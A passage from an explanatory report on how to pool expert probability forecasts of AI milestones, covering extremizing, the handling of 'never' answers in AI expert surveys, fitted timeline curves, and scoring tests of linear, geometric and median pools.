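The ministry could avoid these contradictions by extremizing the whole distribution. It would raise the pooled probability of each of the six outcomes (the four periods up to 2100, arrival after 2100, and never) to the power 2.5 and rescale the results to sum to 1. The probability of arrival by 2030 is then 10.2%, and the never-probability is 49.7%. The same factor now nearly doubles the never-probability, whereas it cut it by two thirds when "never" was treated as a yes-or-no question. The difference again comes from the baseline, which is 50% for a yes-or-no question and one sixth for each of six outcomes. The pooled never-probability of 28.6% is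 below the first baseline but well above the second, and no other outcome is far above one sixth.

Neither baseline comes from anything known about AI. Suppose the ministry instead thinks that a well-informed person who had seen none of the experts' evidence would have said 5% for arrival by 2030 and 90% for "ever". The linear pool is above 5% for 2030 and below 90% for "ever", so extremizing makes both tails larger. With a factor of 1.53, the chance of arrival by 2030 rises from 15.2% to 25.5% and the never-probability from 28.6% to 44.1%. With a factor of 2.5, the chance of arrival by 2030 is 53% but the chance that the milestone ever arrives is only 27%, which is impossible because "ever" includes arrival by 2030. A separate baseline for each date can thus make the pooled curve fall over time. To prevent this, the ministry would have to set a baseline for every outcome and rescale all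 the probabilities together.

### Shared evidence

Even with a good baseline, the case for extremizing depends on the experts knowing different things. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that even a little shared information can reverse the correction. In a version of their example, two experts forecast whether a loan will default. They start out considering every default rate equally likely, so the baseline is 50%. Each then looks at two past loans. One sees two defaults and forecasts 75%, while the other sees one default and forecasts 50%, for an average of 62.5%.

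If the two experts looked at four different loans, three of the four defaulted and the right answer is 66.7%, so the average needs extremizing. But suppose both experts saw one of the same loans. That loan must have defaulted, because the first expert saw only defaults. Together they have seen three loans and two defaults, so the right answer is 60%. The average is now too extreme and should move back towards the baseline, although neither expert's answer has changed.

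A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* raised a similar case. Two people each draw a large sample of balls from the same urn, find that a quarter are black, and give a 25% probability that the next ball will be black. Whatever they believed beforehand, the probability based on both samples is still about 25%. The essay's author replied that this evidence isn't independent in the relevant sense, because each person could expect the other to find the same proportion. The reply is correct, but the ministry can use it only if it knows which kind of evidence its experts have.

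AI experts probably share much of their information. They read the same papers, see the same benchmark results and often know one another's published forecasts. Lichtendahl and colleagues expect shared information to be common among real experts, who tend to have similar training and use similar models. Some AI experts may have private knowledge, for instance of unreleased systems, but if five of them have heard about the same system, that counts as one piece of evidence.

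A smaller factor can allow for this. For k equally well-informed experts whose evidence has correlation ρ, the central term in Lichtendahl and colleagues' formula is a factor of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

which they apply on a scale much like log odds, measured from the base rate, with a further adjustment for the evidence each expert lacks. For five experts, this term is 5 if the evidence is uncorrelated, 1.7 if the correlation is 0.5 and 1.2 if it is 0.8. Identical evidence gives 1, which means no extremizing. On repeated questions, such as loan defaults, you can estimate the weights from past cases. The ministry would have to guess the correlation.

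### Experts who are already extreme

Extremizing corrects a pooled forecast that is too close to 50%, but *AIA Forecaster* points out that it adds to the error if the forecast is on the wrong side of 50%. In the example panel, at least one of A and E is already badly overconfident. If E's 0% is a mistake, extremizing the linear pool may partly correct the resulting error or add to it, depending on the date. The geometric pool stays at 0% whatever extremizing factor is used, because E's forecast is 0%.

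One could shrink the factor as disagreement grows, since experts who contradict one another cannot all have good evidence. The linear pool already behaves somewhat like this. For the two experts with tenfold errors, it equals the geometric pool with its log odds multiplied by 0.66. With hundredfold errors, the linear pool is 25% and the multiplier is 0.24. Extremizing the linear pool by a fixed factor of 2.5 cancels this protection when the experts disagree most.

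But disagreement can also be a reason for a larger factor. Experts who differ may hold separate pieces of the evidence, which makes extremizing more useful. Those who give nearly the same answer may just have read the same things. The spread of the answers doesn't show which explanation is right. With no past outcomes, no agreed baseline and no measure of how much the experts' evidence overlaps, the ministry has no good reason to use a factor other than 1 for this panel. It would have a better case if it asked the experts what their forecasts rest on and found that several had moved in the same direction for different reasons.

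## How have surveys of AI experts counted "never", and how much does the pooling rule change their results?

Real surveys of AI experts have included answers like E's since at least 2006. That year, the organisers of the AI@50 conference at Dartmouth College asked participants when machines would first be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 50 chose "never", 50 chose "more than 50 years", 14 chose 26 to 50 years, and nine expected it within 25 years. The organisers did not publish the results, but Müller and Bostrom obtained them and printed them in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

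If all 123 votes count, 19% of the participants expected full simulation within 50 years. Leaving out the "never" votes raises the figure to 32%. The median answer is "more than 50 years" in both cases, so reporting only the median would hide the difference.

The share of "never" also depended heavily on the question. On the same day, 21% of voters said we will never understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought, and 14% said the same of its architecture. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) describes a later poll in which Oren Etzioni asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive. 25% chose "never", 67.5% chose "more than 25 years", 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years and nobody chose the next ten years.

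Polls like these count "never" answers but don't record how sure each participant is. A participant who gave full simulation a 45% chance of ever happening and one who thought it impossible could both have voted "never".

### A box marked "never"

Müller and Bostrom's own survey, from 2012 and 2013, invited about 550 people from four groups, and 170 replied. It asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a machine would exist that could match or beat an ordinary person in most professions, assuming no major disruption to science. They could pick any year up to 5000 or tick a box marked "never".

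Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. The last column below shows roughly what the mean would have been if they had entered each "never" as the year 5000, assuming all 170 people answered every question.

| Chance of the milestone | Ticked "never" | Median of the other answers | Mean of the other answers | Mean with "never" as 5000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 (1.2%) | 2022 | 2036 | 2071 |
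| 50% | 7 (4.1%) | 2040 | 2081 | 2201 |
| 90% | 28 (16.5%) | 2075 | 2183 | 2647 |

Leaving out "never" makes the results too early, because it removes only answers from the late end. The median for 50% changes little, since only seven of 170 answers are missing. For 90%, 28 are missing. Adding them back at the late end would move the median to the date by which about 60% of the other 142 people expected to be 90% sure. That date can't be earlier than 2075, and is probably later.

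The three medians also come from three different groups of respondents. In their summary, Müller and Bostrom write that respondents saw a 50% chance around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. But the 2075 figure omits 28 people, most of whom gave a date for the 50% chance.

Someone who ticks "never" beside 90% puts the chance of the milestone ever arriving below 90%, but isn't necessarily a sceptic like E. In the example panel, D would tick the box for 90% and give years for 10% and 50%. If the respondents were consistent, their ticks imply a never-probability of 10% or less for 142 people, between 10% and 50% for 21, between 50% and 90% for five, and above 90% for two. The linear pool's never-probability is then between about 4% and 18%, which are the averages of the lowest and highest values these ranges allow. That is a wide range, but it uses answers that the published averages left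 out.

Respondents probably did not all answer consistently, though. Earlier in the questionnaire, they chose from a list the research approaches that might contribute most to such a machine, and 17.8% (about 30 people) chose "no method will ever contribute to this aim". Only seven ticked "never" for a 50% chance. Unless they skipped the 50% question, more than 20 people who had said no method would ever contribute named a year by which the machine was as likely as not to exist.

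The means are later than the medians by 14, 41 and 108 years. Müller and Bostrom explain that outliers can occur only on the late side, since nobody can answer with a year in the past. Using the mean instead of the median can change which group looks more optimistic. For a 50% chance, people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence had a median of 2040, ten years earlier than a group of highly cited AI researchers. But their mean was 2073, one year later than the researchers' mean.

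### Two ways to ask for a date

Most of the dates people now quote come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts first ran in 2016. That first survey had 352 respondents (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). The 2023 edition had 2,778 respondents, all researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

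The survey asks about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimate when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions are about feasibility, not adoption. In 2023, the pooled forecast reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, even though an occupation is arguably just a bundle of tasks and the dates should therefore be close.

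Grace and colleagues don't know why. Respondents were told to assume that science continues without major disruption when answering the tasks question, but not when answering the occupations question. An expert who expects a war or a lasting ban could therefore allow for it only in the occupations answer, which matters when counting "never".

Each question also comes in two framings. Half of the respondents see fixed years and give the probability that the milestone will be feasible within, say, 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half see fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and say how many years it will take to reach each. (The tasks question uses 40 years in place of 50, because of a mistake in an earlier edition that the organisers kept for consistency. A 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used both framings too, and kept the 40 years for one of its two samples to match.)

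In the fixed-years framing, a sceptic can simply give low numbers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, reports the answers before any curve fitting. The mean of the answers is the linear pool for that date and the median is the median pool, so the two rules can be compared directly:

| Feasible within | Tasks, linear pool | Tasks, median pool | Occupations, linear pool | Occupations, median pool |
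|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 18.3% | 10% | 6.0% | 0% |
| 20 years | 34.7% | 30% | 12.3% | 2% |
| 40 years | 54.6% | 50% | not asked | not asked |
| 50 years | not asked | not asked | 24.7% | 10% |

For tasks, the two rules differ by four to eight percentage points. For occupations, the linear pool gives a one in four chance of full automation within 50 years (by 2073), about two and a half times the median pool's one in ten.

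At least half of the respondents gave 0% for occupations within ten years, so the median pool is zero there. At least 15% still gave 0% for 50 years. Some of them may have meant "never", others "not in the next 50 years", and others a small chance that they rounded down, but the survey had no question to distinguish these meanings.

In the fixed-probabilities framing, a sceptic has a harder time. The question asks for the number of years until a 90% chance, as if there were bound to be one. Respondents typed their answers into a text field, and a few wrote "never" or "infinity". Grace and colleagues replaced these with 100,000,000 years. The average date then becomes absurd, as averages that include "never" do:

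| Years until a chance of | Tasks, mean | Tasks, median | Occupations, mean | Occupations, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41 | 5 | 508,000 | 40 |
| 50% | 1,310 | 20 | 784,000 | 70 |
| 90% | 457,000 | 50 | 1,010,000 | 100 |

About 390 people answered the occupations question in this framing. Three answers of 100,000,000 years would be enough to produce the mean of 784,000. The other two occupation means are consistent with about two such answers for 10% and about four for 90%. So probably only about 1% of respondents wrote "never" for 90%, compared with the 16.5% who ticked the "never" box in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

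The two surveys had different respondents and milestones, and took place a decade apart. But AI researchers gave such late dates for the full automation of labour that it would be surprising if so few of them had real doubts about reaching 90%. More likely, people tend to give a number when asked for one, and say "never" more readily when it is listed as an option.

### The framing against the pooling rule

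For questions about tasks, the framing changed the results more than the pooling rule did. The linear pool reached 50% after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities framing and 34 years in the fixed-years framing. The median pool reached it after 20 and 40 years, respectively. Changing the rule moved the date by three or six years, while changing the framing moved it by 17 or 20. Grace and colleagues don't know which framing is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

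Other choices changed the results as much. Asking about occupations instead of tasks made the forecast date 69 years later. Asking about tasks in 2023 instead of 2022 made it 13 years earlier. The choice of experts matters too. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half of a group of forecasters that included many junior AI professionals expected human-level AI by 2030.

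The pooling rule has little effect on the 50% date because the mean and the median of a set of probabilities tend to be close when the experts are spread fairly evenly around 50%. It has a larger effect near the two ends of the curve, and also for occupations, where respondents disagree most.

### How a fitted curve removes "never"

Grace and colleagues could not average the answers directly, because half of them are probabilities and half are dates. They instead fitted a curve to each respondent's three answers, then averaged the curves for each year. This is a linear pool of the fitted curves, not of the original answers.

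Each curve is a gamma distribution, a common choice for waiting times. It has two adjustable numbers, one that sets its shape and one that stretches it along the time axis. For each respondent, a computer finds the two numbers that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities.

Every gamma curve rises to 100%, so it cannot represent a probability that the milestone never arrives and treats it as a chance of late arrival instead. Suppose D, from the example panel, fills in a survey in 2026 and gives 1% by 2030, 5% by 2040, 20% by 2060 and 50% by 2100. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.75 and a scale of 52 years matches all four figures after rounding. But D thinks there is only a 70% chance that the milestone will ever arrive, while the curve passes 70% in about 2137 and reaches about 89% by 2200.

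A better-fitting curve would not solve this, because the curve already matches everything D said about dates. The survey would have to ask D for the probability that the event ever happens.

The fitted curve represents respondents who do write "never" little better. For example, a respondent might expect a 10% chance after 30 years and a 50% chance after 100, and write "never" beside 90%. That last answer is recorded as 90% after 100,000,000 years. A gamma curve can pass through the first two points exactly, but it reaches 100% long before the third date. It misses the third point by only ten percentage points, and any curve that came closer would miss the others by more. The fit therefore ignores "never" and gives the respondent a 90% chance after about 240 years.

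This would explain why Grace and colleagues found that the number they used for "never" did not affect their results. Adamczewski noticed the same pattern in other answers. When a gamma curve cannot match all three points, it often fits two well and misses the one for 10% or 90%. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points. This hardly changed the pooled forecast, perhaps because most of the gamma fits were already acceptable. But his curves also end at 100%, so the comparison doesn't show how much the results would change if respondents could assign a probability to "never".

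If a respondent writes "never" for all three probabilities, the fitted curve reaches 50% only after 100,000,000 years and, with any ordinary shape, adds almost nothing to the pooled probability for this century. The method therefore treats complete sceptics roughly as the linear pool should, but it treats partial sceptics as if they expected the milestone late.

### Mean and median pooling in the reanalysis

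Adamczewski's main table gives the years in which three versions of the pooled forecast reach 20%, 50% and 80%:

| Question and pooling rule | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, linear pool of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, linear pool of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median pool of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The table's 50% date for occupations is 2110, but Grace and colleagues published 2116, which Adamczewski also quotes in his text. He rewrote the analysis software from scratch, which may explain the difference. The difference matters little, because the pooled curve is so flat by then that six years probably correspond to less than three percentage points of probability.

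Besides using a different pooling rule, the last row combines the two questions with equal weight and uses the flexible curves, so the gap between 2047 and 2073 doesn't measure the effect of taking medians alone.

The table still sets a limit on that effect. A linear pool of both questions would have to reach 80% between 2110 and 2843, because the average of two curves cannot reach a level before either curve does or after both have. The median pool reaches 80% in 2103, which is at least seven years earlier and may be centuries earlier. Because the type of curve made little difference, the pooling rule must account for most of that change.

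Adamczewski found the same pattern for tasks, occupations as a whole, and four individual occupations, including surgeon and truck driver. The median pool starts below the linear pool and later overtakes it, so it puts more of its probability in the middle decades and looks more confident.

The answers about occupations show why. For 2040 and 2060, most fitted curves give very low probabilities, and a minority give high ones that raise the mean but not the median. By 2080 and 2100, one large group is near 0% and another is near 100%. By 2500, a majority is almost certain that full automation will be feasible, but enough people give much lower probabilities to lower the mean.

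Those people determine the linear pool's 80% date of 2843. That date exists only if the pooled probability of "never" is below 20%, which the gamma curves guarantee by setting every respondent's probability of "never" to zero. The linear pool of the example panel, where E says "never" and D gives it 30%, doesn't reach 80% in any year.

Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median improves on the mean. He chose it for the practical reason that it gives the same result whether he pools probabilities or dates. He is more confident about showing how far the respondents disagree. When he combined the two questions, a quarter of the fitted curves gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. For 2103, the middle half of the curves gave it between 25% and 100%.

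He also combined the questions because readers tend to pick one. Among the first 20 works that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey, seven reported a date for human-level AI. Six of these gave only the date for tasks, which is earlier, and one gave the dates for both tasks and occupations. Sarma and colleagues also give both, but they say the date for occupations requires economic deployment, although the survey told respondents to ignore adoption. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents may have misread the question in the same way.

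### Why the geometric pool was unusable

Adamczewski also wanted to try the geometric pool, but a single probability of 0% or 100% determines its result. For almost any year, many of the fitted curves in this dataset are so close to 0% or 100% that a computer treats them as exactly 0% or 100%.

Rounding also introduces a bias. Computers can store a number such as 0.000000000000000001, but they round one minus that number to exactly 1. A very confident "yes" therefore becomes a veto sooner than an equally confident "no". Better software could fix this, but not the many answers of exactly 0% or 100% that respondents typed themselves. More than a quarter of those asked whether machines would be able to do the job of a retail salesperson within 50 years said 100%.

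He then capped the extreme answers (winsorizing) and compared the geometric pool under different caps with the linear pool. The geometric pool roughly matched the linear pool, and so the published forecasts, when he raised every answer below 10% to 10% and lowered every answer above 90% to 90%.

The comparison is informal and concerns one dataset, but the example panel gives a similar result. With all five experts and the same cap, the geometric pool is 17% by 2030, 32% by 2040, 52% by 2060, 67% by 2100 and 74% for "ever". The linear pool is 15%, 33%, 51%, 65% and 71%, respectively.

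Adamczewski considers this a severe cap. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents say when they will be 10% and 90% sure, so it would be odd to ask for those levels and then distrust anything beyond them. A looser cap, such as 1% and 99%, would give the extreme answers more influence. Because the choice of cap changes the result so much, he doesn't recommend the method for a headline figure.

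### A separate question about "never"

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues ran a newer survey in May 2024, reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They asked 582 AI researchers and 825 members of the US public when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it would perceive or feel things from its own point of view. They also asked directly for the probability that this will never happen.

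The researchers' median probability for "never" was 10%, and their mean was 28.7%. The linear pool and the median pool therefore differ by almost 19 percentage points, more than for any date in the table below. A quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less, and another quarter answered 50% or more. The median is near the low end of that range, while the high answers pull up the mean. Among the public, the median was 25% and the mean 37.1%.

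Researchers answered the question about dates in one of the usual two framings. Those asked about fixed dates gave a median probability of 1% for 2024, 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. Those asked about fixed probabilities gave median years of 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%. The second group could not choose "never", and Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made its dates too early. They also dropped any answer of 9999 or later, which makes the dates earlier, as does leaving out the "never" answers in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

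On the separate question, a quarter of the researchers gave at least a 50% chance that AI will never have subjective experience. At least a quarter therefore can't consistently name a year by which they think AI is 90% likely to have it. Yet the fixed-probabilities group supplied 239 usable years for 90%, only five fewer than for 50%. Because respondents were randomly assigned a framing, about 60 of those 239 years probably came from people whose answer to the separate question implies that there is no such year.

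Dreksler and colleagues also fitted a curve to each person's three answers. They had planned to use gamma curves but rejected them because two adjustable numbers can't match three points. Instead, a program tried four more flexible families in turn and kept the first that fitted closely. None worked for 109 people, about 9% of those it tried, and they were left with no curve at all. For the researchers, pooling the fitted curves in two ways gives:

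| AI with subjective experience by | Linear pool | Median pool |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 11% | 1% |
| 2030 | 23% | 10% |
| 2034 | 31% | 20% |
| 2040 | 41% | 33% |
| 2050 | 50% | 50% |
| 2060 | 57% | 59% |
| 2070 | 62% | 67% |
| 2080 | 65% | 74% |

These figures isolate the effect of the pooling rule better than Adamczewski's table does, because both columns use the same people, question and curves. Both pools reach 50% in 2050, but the linear pool reaches 20% in about 2029 and the median pool in 2034. For 2030, the linear pool gives more than twice the median pool's probability. After 2050 the order reverses, as it did in the survey on human-level AI.

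The new curves still end at 100%, because the fit used only the answers about dates. The mean probability of "never" was 28.7%, so the researchers' linear pool should level off at about 71%. It reaches 65% by 2080 and is still rising then. For a forecast of the next century, the survey's separate answer about "never" is a better guide than an extension of the curve.

### Whether first, then when

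The 2023 results are the most recent from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The organisers ran a fourth wave in 2024, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* from October 2025 said the results were coming soon, but AI Impacts had not posted them on its blog by May 2026.

The most recent large two-part expert forecast is the AGI forecast from the first section, which the Forecasting Research Institute collected from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The experts first gave the chance that AGI arrives before 2100 (median 80%) and then gave dates assuming it does (median 2050). Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047.

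This design avoids most of the problems above. Experts who doubt that AGI will arrive don't have to invent a year for it, and their doubt doesn't turn into a late date. An expert who thinks AGI is impossible can answer 0% to the first question, and the summary of answers to the second question then describes only when AGI would arrive.

The date of 2050 needs its condition, however. Without the condition, the calculation in the first section put the 50% date at about 2057.

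That calculation multiplies the median answers to two questions, which may come from different experts. For example, suppose three experts give AGI a 95%, 80% and 20% chance of arriving this century. They also give 90%, 50% and 20% chances that it arrives by 2050 if it arrives this century, but we don't know which expert gave which of these answers. The product of the two medians is 80% × 50%, or 40%.

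If the expert who said 95% also said 50%, the one who said 80% also said 90%, and the one who said 20% also said 20%, their overall chances by 2050 are 47.5%, 72% and 4%, with a median of 47.5%. If they instead said 90%, 20% and 50% respectively, their overall chances are 85.5%, 16% and 10%, with a median of 16%. The published medians would be the same in both cases.

Which pairing is more accurate depends on how experts think about AI. Those who doubt that AGI will arrive this century may also expect it to come late if it does. Or they may think that current methods will either succeed soon or fail altogether, in which case a low first answer goes with an early date. The Institute could settle the matter by multiplying each expert's two answers together before taking the median. The resulting date would replace the rough estimate of 2057.

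## Which pooling rule has been most accurate, and does the evidence cover rare and distant events?

Researchers have compared the pooling rules on questions with known answers. The surveys in the previous section can't be used for this because most of the dates they cover are still to come. The geometric pool has often been slightly more accurate than the linear pool, but the tests contain few rare events and no distant ones, and the ministry's choice of rule matters most for those events.

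### Two ways to score a probability

Most of these tests use one of two scores, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. (This is the logarithmic rule from the discussion of geometric pooling, with its sign reversed.)

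A forecast of 80% has a Brier score of 0.04 and a log score of 0.22 if the event happens, or 0.64 and 1.61 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 and 0.69 either way. The Brier score cannot exceed 1, while the log score has no upper limit, so the two differ most when a confident forecast is wrong.

### Geopolitics, trivia and Metaculus

Satopää and colleagues compared pooling rules on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. Their extremized geometric pool had the best Brier score. The plain geometric pool beat both the linear pool and the median but did worse than some of the more complex methods. Despite the large number of experts, the rules could be scored against only 69 outcomes. If each event had had a 1% chance of happening, there would have been about a 50% chance that none of them did.

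Seaver (1978), in *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals*, found hardly any difference between the linear and geometric pools. Ten groups of four people, mostly graduate students, answered 100 general-knowledge questions with two options each. Their results, converted to Brier scores, were 0.219 for the linear pool and 0.215 for the geometric pool before the group members talked to one another. After they talked, the order reversed, with 0.212 for the linear pool and 0.222 for the geometric pool.

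The near tie may have occurred because the answers lay between 5% and 95%, although Seaver's payment sheet also listed 99% and 100%. The rules give similar results when answers are moderate. In one simulation of ten-person panels, the linear and geometric pools usually differed by no more than three percentage points when most answers were between 10% and 90%, but could differ by up to 18 points when most were between 0.7% and 99.2%.

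Seaver's participants also knew little about the questions. Before discussion, they gave the correct option an average probability of only 55%. Seaver tried extremizing the geometric pool by factors from 1 to 10, and the best factor was 1, meaning no extremizing. Multiplying the four people's odds together, which is right if their evidence is independent, gave a score of 0.253, slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

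A forum user later ran a larger test on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. The median question had 78 forecasters. The main comparison gave more weight to forecasts that people had updated recently, as Metaculus itself did:

| Pooling rule | Brier score | Log score | Log score without recency weights | Log score on 330 later questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
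| Geometric pool | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.409 | 0.290 |
| Median pool | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.417 | 0.294 |
| Geometric pool, extremized by 2.5 | 0.115 | 0.386 | 0.430 | not reported |
| Linear pool | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.438 | 0.310 |

The gaps in score are small. Giving every actual outcome a probability of 69.1% would produce a log score of 0.370, and giving each 67.6% would produce 0.392. The figures came without margins of error, so it is hard to say how much of the ranking is luck, though the geometric pool also led on the later questions.

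Weighting forecasts by recency mattered more than the choice of pooling rule. It improved the log score by 0.037 to 0.046, while the best and worst rules with recency weights differed by only 0.022. Even the recency-weighted linear pool beat the unweighted geometric pool. The ministry can't weight by recency if all its experts answer in the same month, but it could stop using answers from a survey several years old.

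The extremized pool had the best Brier score in the table but the third-best log score. A few confident mistakes would produce this pattern, because the log score penalizes them much more heavily than the Brier score does. The forum user also noted that the Metaculus crowd was underconfident before 2020 and improved later, so an extremizing factor that helped on the older questions would have been too large for the newer ones.

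A fifth rule, not in the table, did slightly better than the plain geometric pool, with a log score of 0.368. It takes the geometric mean of the "yes" probabilities without adjusting the result so that "yes" and "no" add up to 100%. This pulls forecasts towards 0%, which helped because Metaculus users tended to overestimate the chance of "yes". The advantage disappeared in a later rerun. Other rules that win tests like these could also be benefiting from offsetting a particular crowd's bias.

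### Newer tests, mostly with AI forecasters

Several of the large comparisons from 2025 and 2026 pool the forecasts of AI systems, which can answer thousands of questions cheaply. *AIA Forecaster* ran one system ten times on each of 1,610 questions. The average of the ten probabilities had a Brier score of 0.1140. Dropping the highest and lowest before averaging gave 0.1142, and the median gave 0.1138. Ten runs of the same system differ largely by chance, so the test shows how the rules handle noise rather than real disagreement.

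*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) also pools repeated runs, and finds that averaging log odds does not consistently beat averaging probabilities. It does point out one advantage of log odds. If the runs agree on about 95% but one in five fails, averaging probabilities lowers the forecast by about nine percentage points, while averaging log odds lowers it by only about four. Those figures are consistent with counting a failed run as 50%. Counting it as 0% would lower the log-odds average much further.

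*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used 70 AI forecasters from ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects questions before their answers are known. It divided them into overlapping groups and measured how often pooling two weaker forecasters matched the best one in their group. Across 1,121 pairs, the equally weighted linear pool did so 6.2% of the time and the geometric pool 4.6%. When a Brier score within 5% of the best forecaster's also counted as a match, the geometric pool did better, at 33.5% against 30.8% for the linear pool.

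Learning the weights from other questions again mattered more. It raised the share of pairs that matched the best forecaster to 28.1% for the linear pool, but only to 7.5% for the geometric pool. The learned weights did not have to add up to 1, so they could also correct probabilities that were too high or too low overall, but this requires a record of past outcomes.

There is less new evidence on human forecasters. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) reports that the median generally beat the mean in three seasons of a forecasting tournament. The COVID-19 hub's results concern numbers of cases and deaths rather than yes-or-no events, so they don't apply here.

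It isn't surprising that the most accurate rule varies, because the right rule depends on what the sources' numbers represent and how the sources are related. For each of several rules, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, simulated situations in which that rule gives exactly the right probability. They also show how a crude test can hide the differences between rules. If two sources give 30% and 80%, the linear pool is 55%, the geometric pool is 57% and multiplying the odds gives 63%. All three are above 50%, so counting correct yes-or-no predictions would not separate them.

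### Rare events

None of these results shows how the rules perform with an expert like E. The code for the Metaculus test places every forecast on a scale from 1% to 99%, so the data contain no forecast of 0%, or even of one in a thousand. If one person had given 0% to an event that then happened, the geometric pool would have had an infinite average log score over all 847 questions and ranked last instead of first.

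Peng and colleagues allow forecasts of exactly 0%, but if one forecast is 0% and none is 100%, they set the pooled forecast to 0% under every rule, including the linear pool. This convention hides how differently the rules would otherwise treat a 0% forecast. Under it, E's answer would give the ministry a linear pool of 0% for 2040 instead of 33%.

Even without such limits, ordinary scores reveal little about small probabilities:

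| Forecast | Brier, event doesn't happen | Brier, event happens | Log, event doesn't happen | Log, event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

When a rare event doesn't happen, the Brier scores of a 1% forecast and a 0.1% forecast differ by only about 0.0001. The linear and geometric pools in the Metaculus test differed by 0.006 on average, 60 times as much, so any difference in how well they handled rare events would have been too small to notice next to their differences on ordinary questions.

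Each time the event fails to happen, the odds in favour of the 0.1% forecast over the 1% forecast rise by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. Starting from even odds, it takes roughly 330 independent, comparable questions without a single occurrence to reach 20 to 1. Separating 0.01% from 0.1% to the same standard takes about 3,300. One occurrence multiplies the odds in favour of the 1% forecast over the 0.1% forecast by ten, which cancels the evidence from about 250 questions on which the event didn't happen.

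The Brier score can also reward a forecaster for saying 0%. Suppose a kind of event happens in four cases out of 1,000. Someone who says 0% every time gets a total Brier score of 4.00, slightly better than the 4.02 for someone who says 1% every time. The log score favours the 1% forecaster. In general, the Brier score favours 0% over any forecast more than twice the true rate. *The problem with the Brier score* argues from similar cases that the score encourages forecasts that are too small or even zero.

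Averaging Brier scores over common and rare events can also hide skill at forecasting the rare ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but answers 50% to all the other questions, for an average Brier score of 0.125. Another gives only the base rate for the rare events but does moderately well on the rest, and scores about 0.10. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster ranks higher, although a ministry worried about rare disasters would want the first. The paper recommends reporting the log score and calibration alongside the Brier score.

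Seaver ran one test that bears directly on the tails. In a second session, the groups gave whole distributions for unknown percentages. If these were well calibrated, only 2% of the true values would fall below a distribution's 1st percentile or above its 99th. For individual participants, 25.1% did, so they were badly overconfident. The linear pool reduced this to 5.0%. A multiplicative pool, which is the same as the logarithmic pool for the curves Seaver used, reduced it only to 23.7%.

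This difference favours the linear pool and is much larger than any in the yes-or-no tests. It fits the theory that extra spread helps when experts are overconfident, and it is a reason to distrust a logarithmic pool of such experts. But the questions were trivia with true values between 10% and 90%, and no participant could answer "never", so the result doesn't show how much probability to leave in the far tail of an AI forecast.

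### Forecasts of AI progress

Some forecasts of AI progress have now come due. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are known. Four of them asked about AI systems' results on tests, and both groups gave low probabilities to what happened:

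| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Earlier contests had a similar result. Sarma and colleagues describe forecasts that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected between 2021 and 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. The machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, but the superforecasters still expected too little progress.

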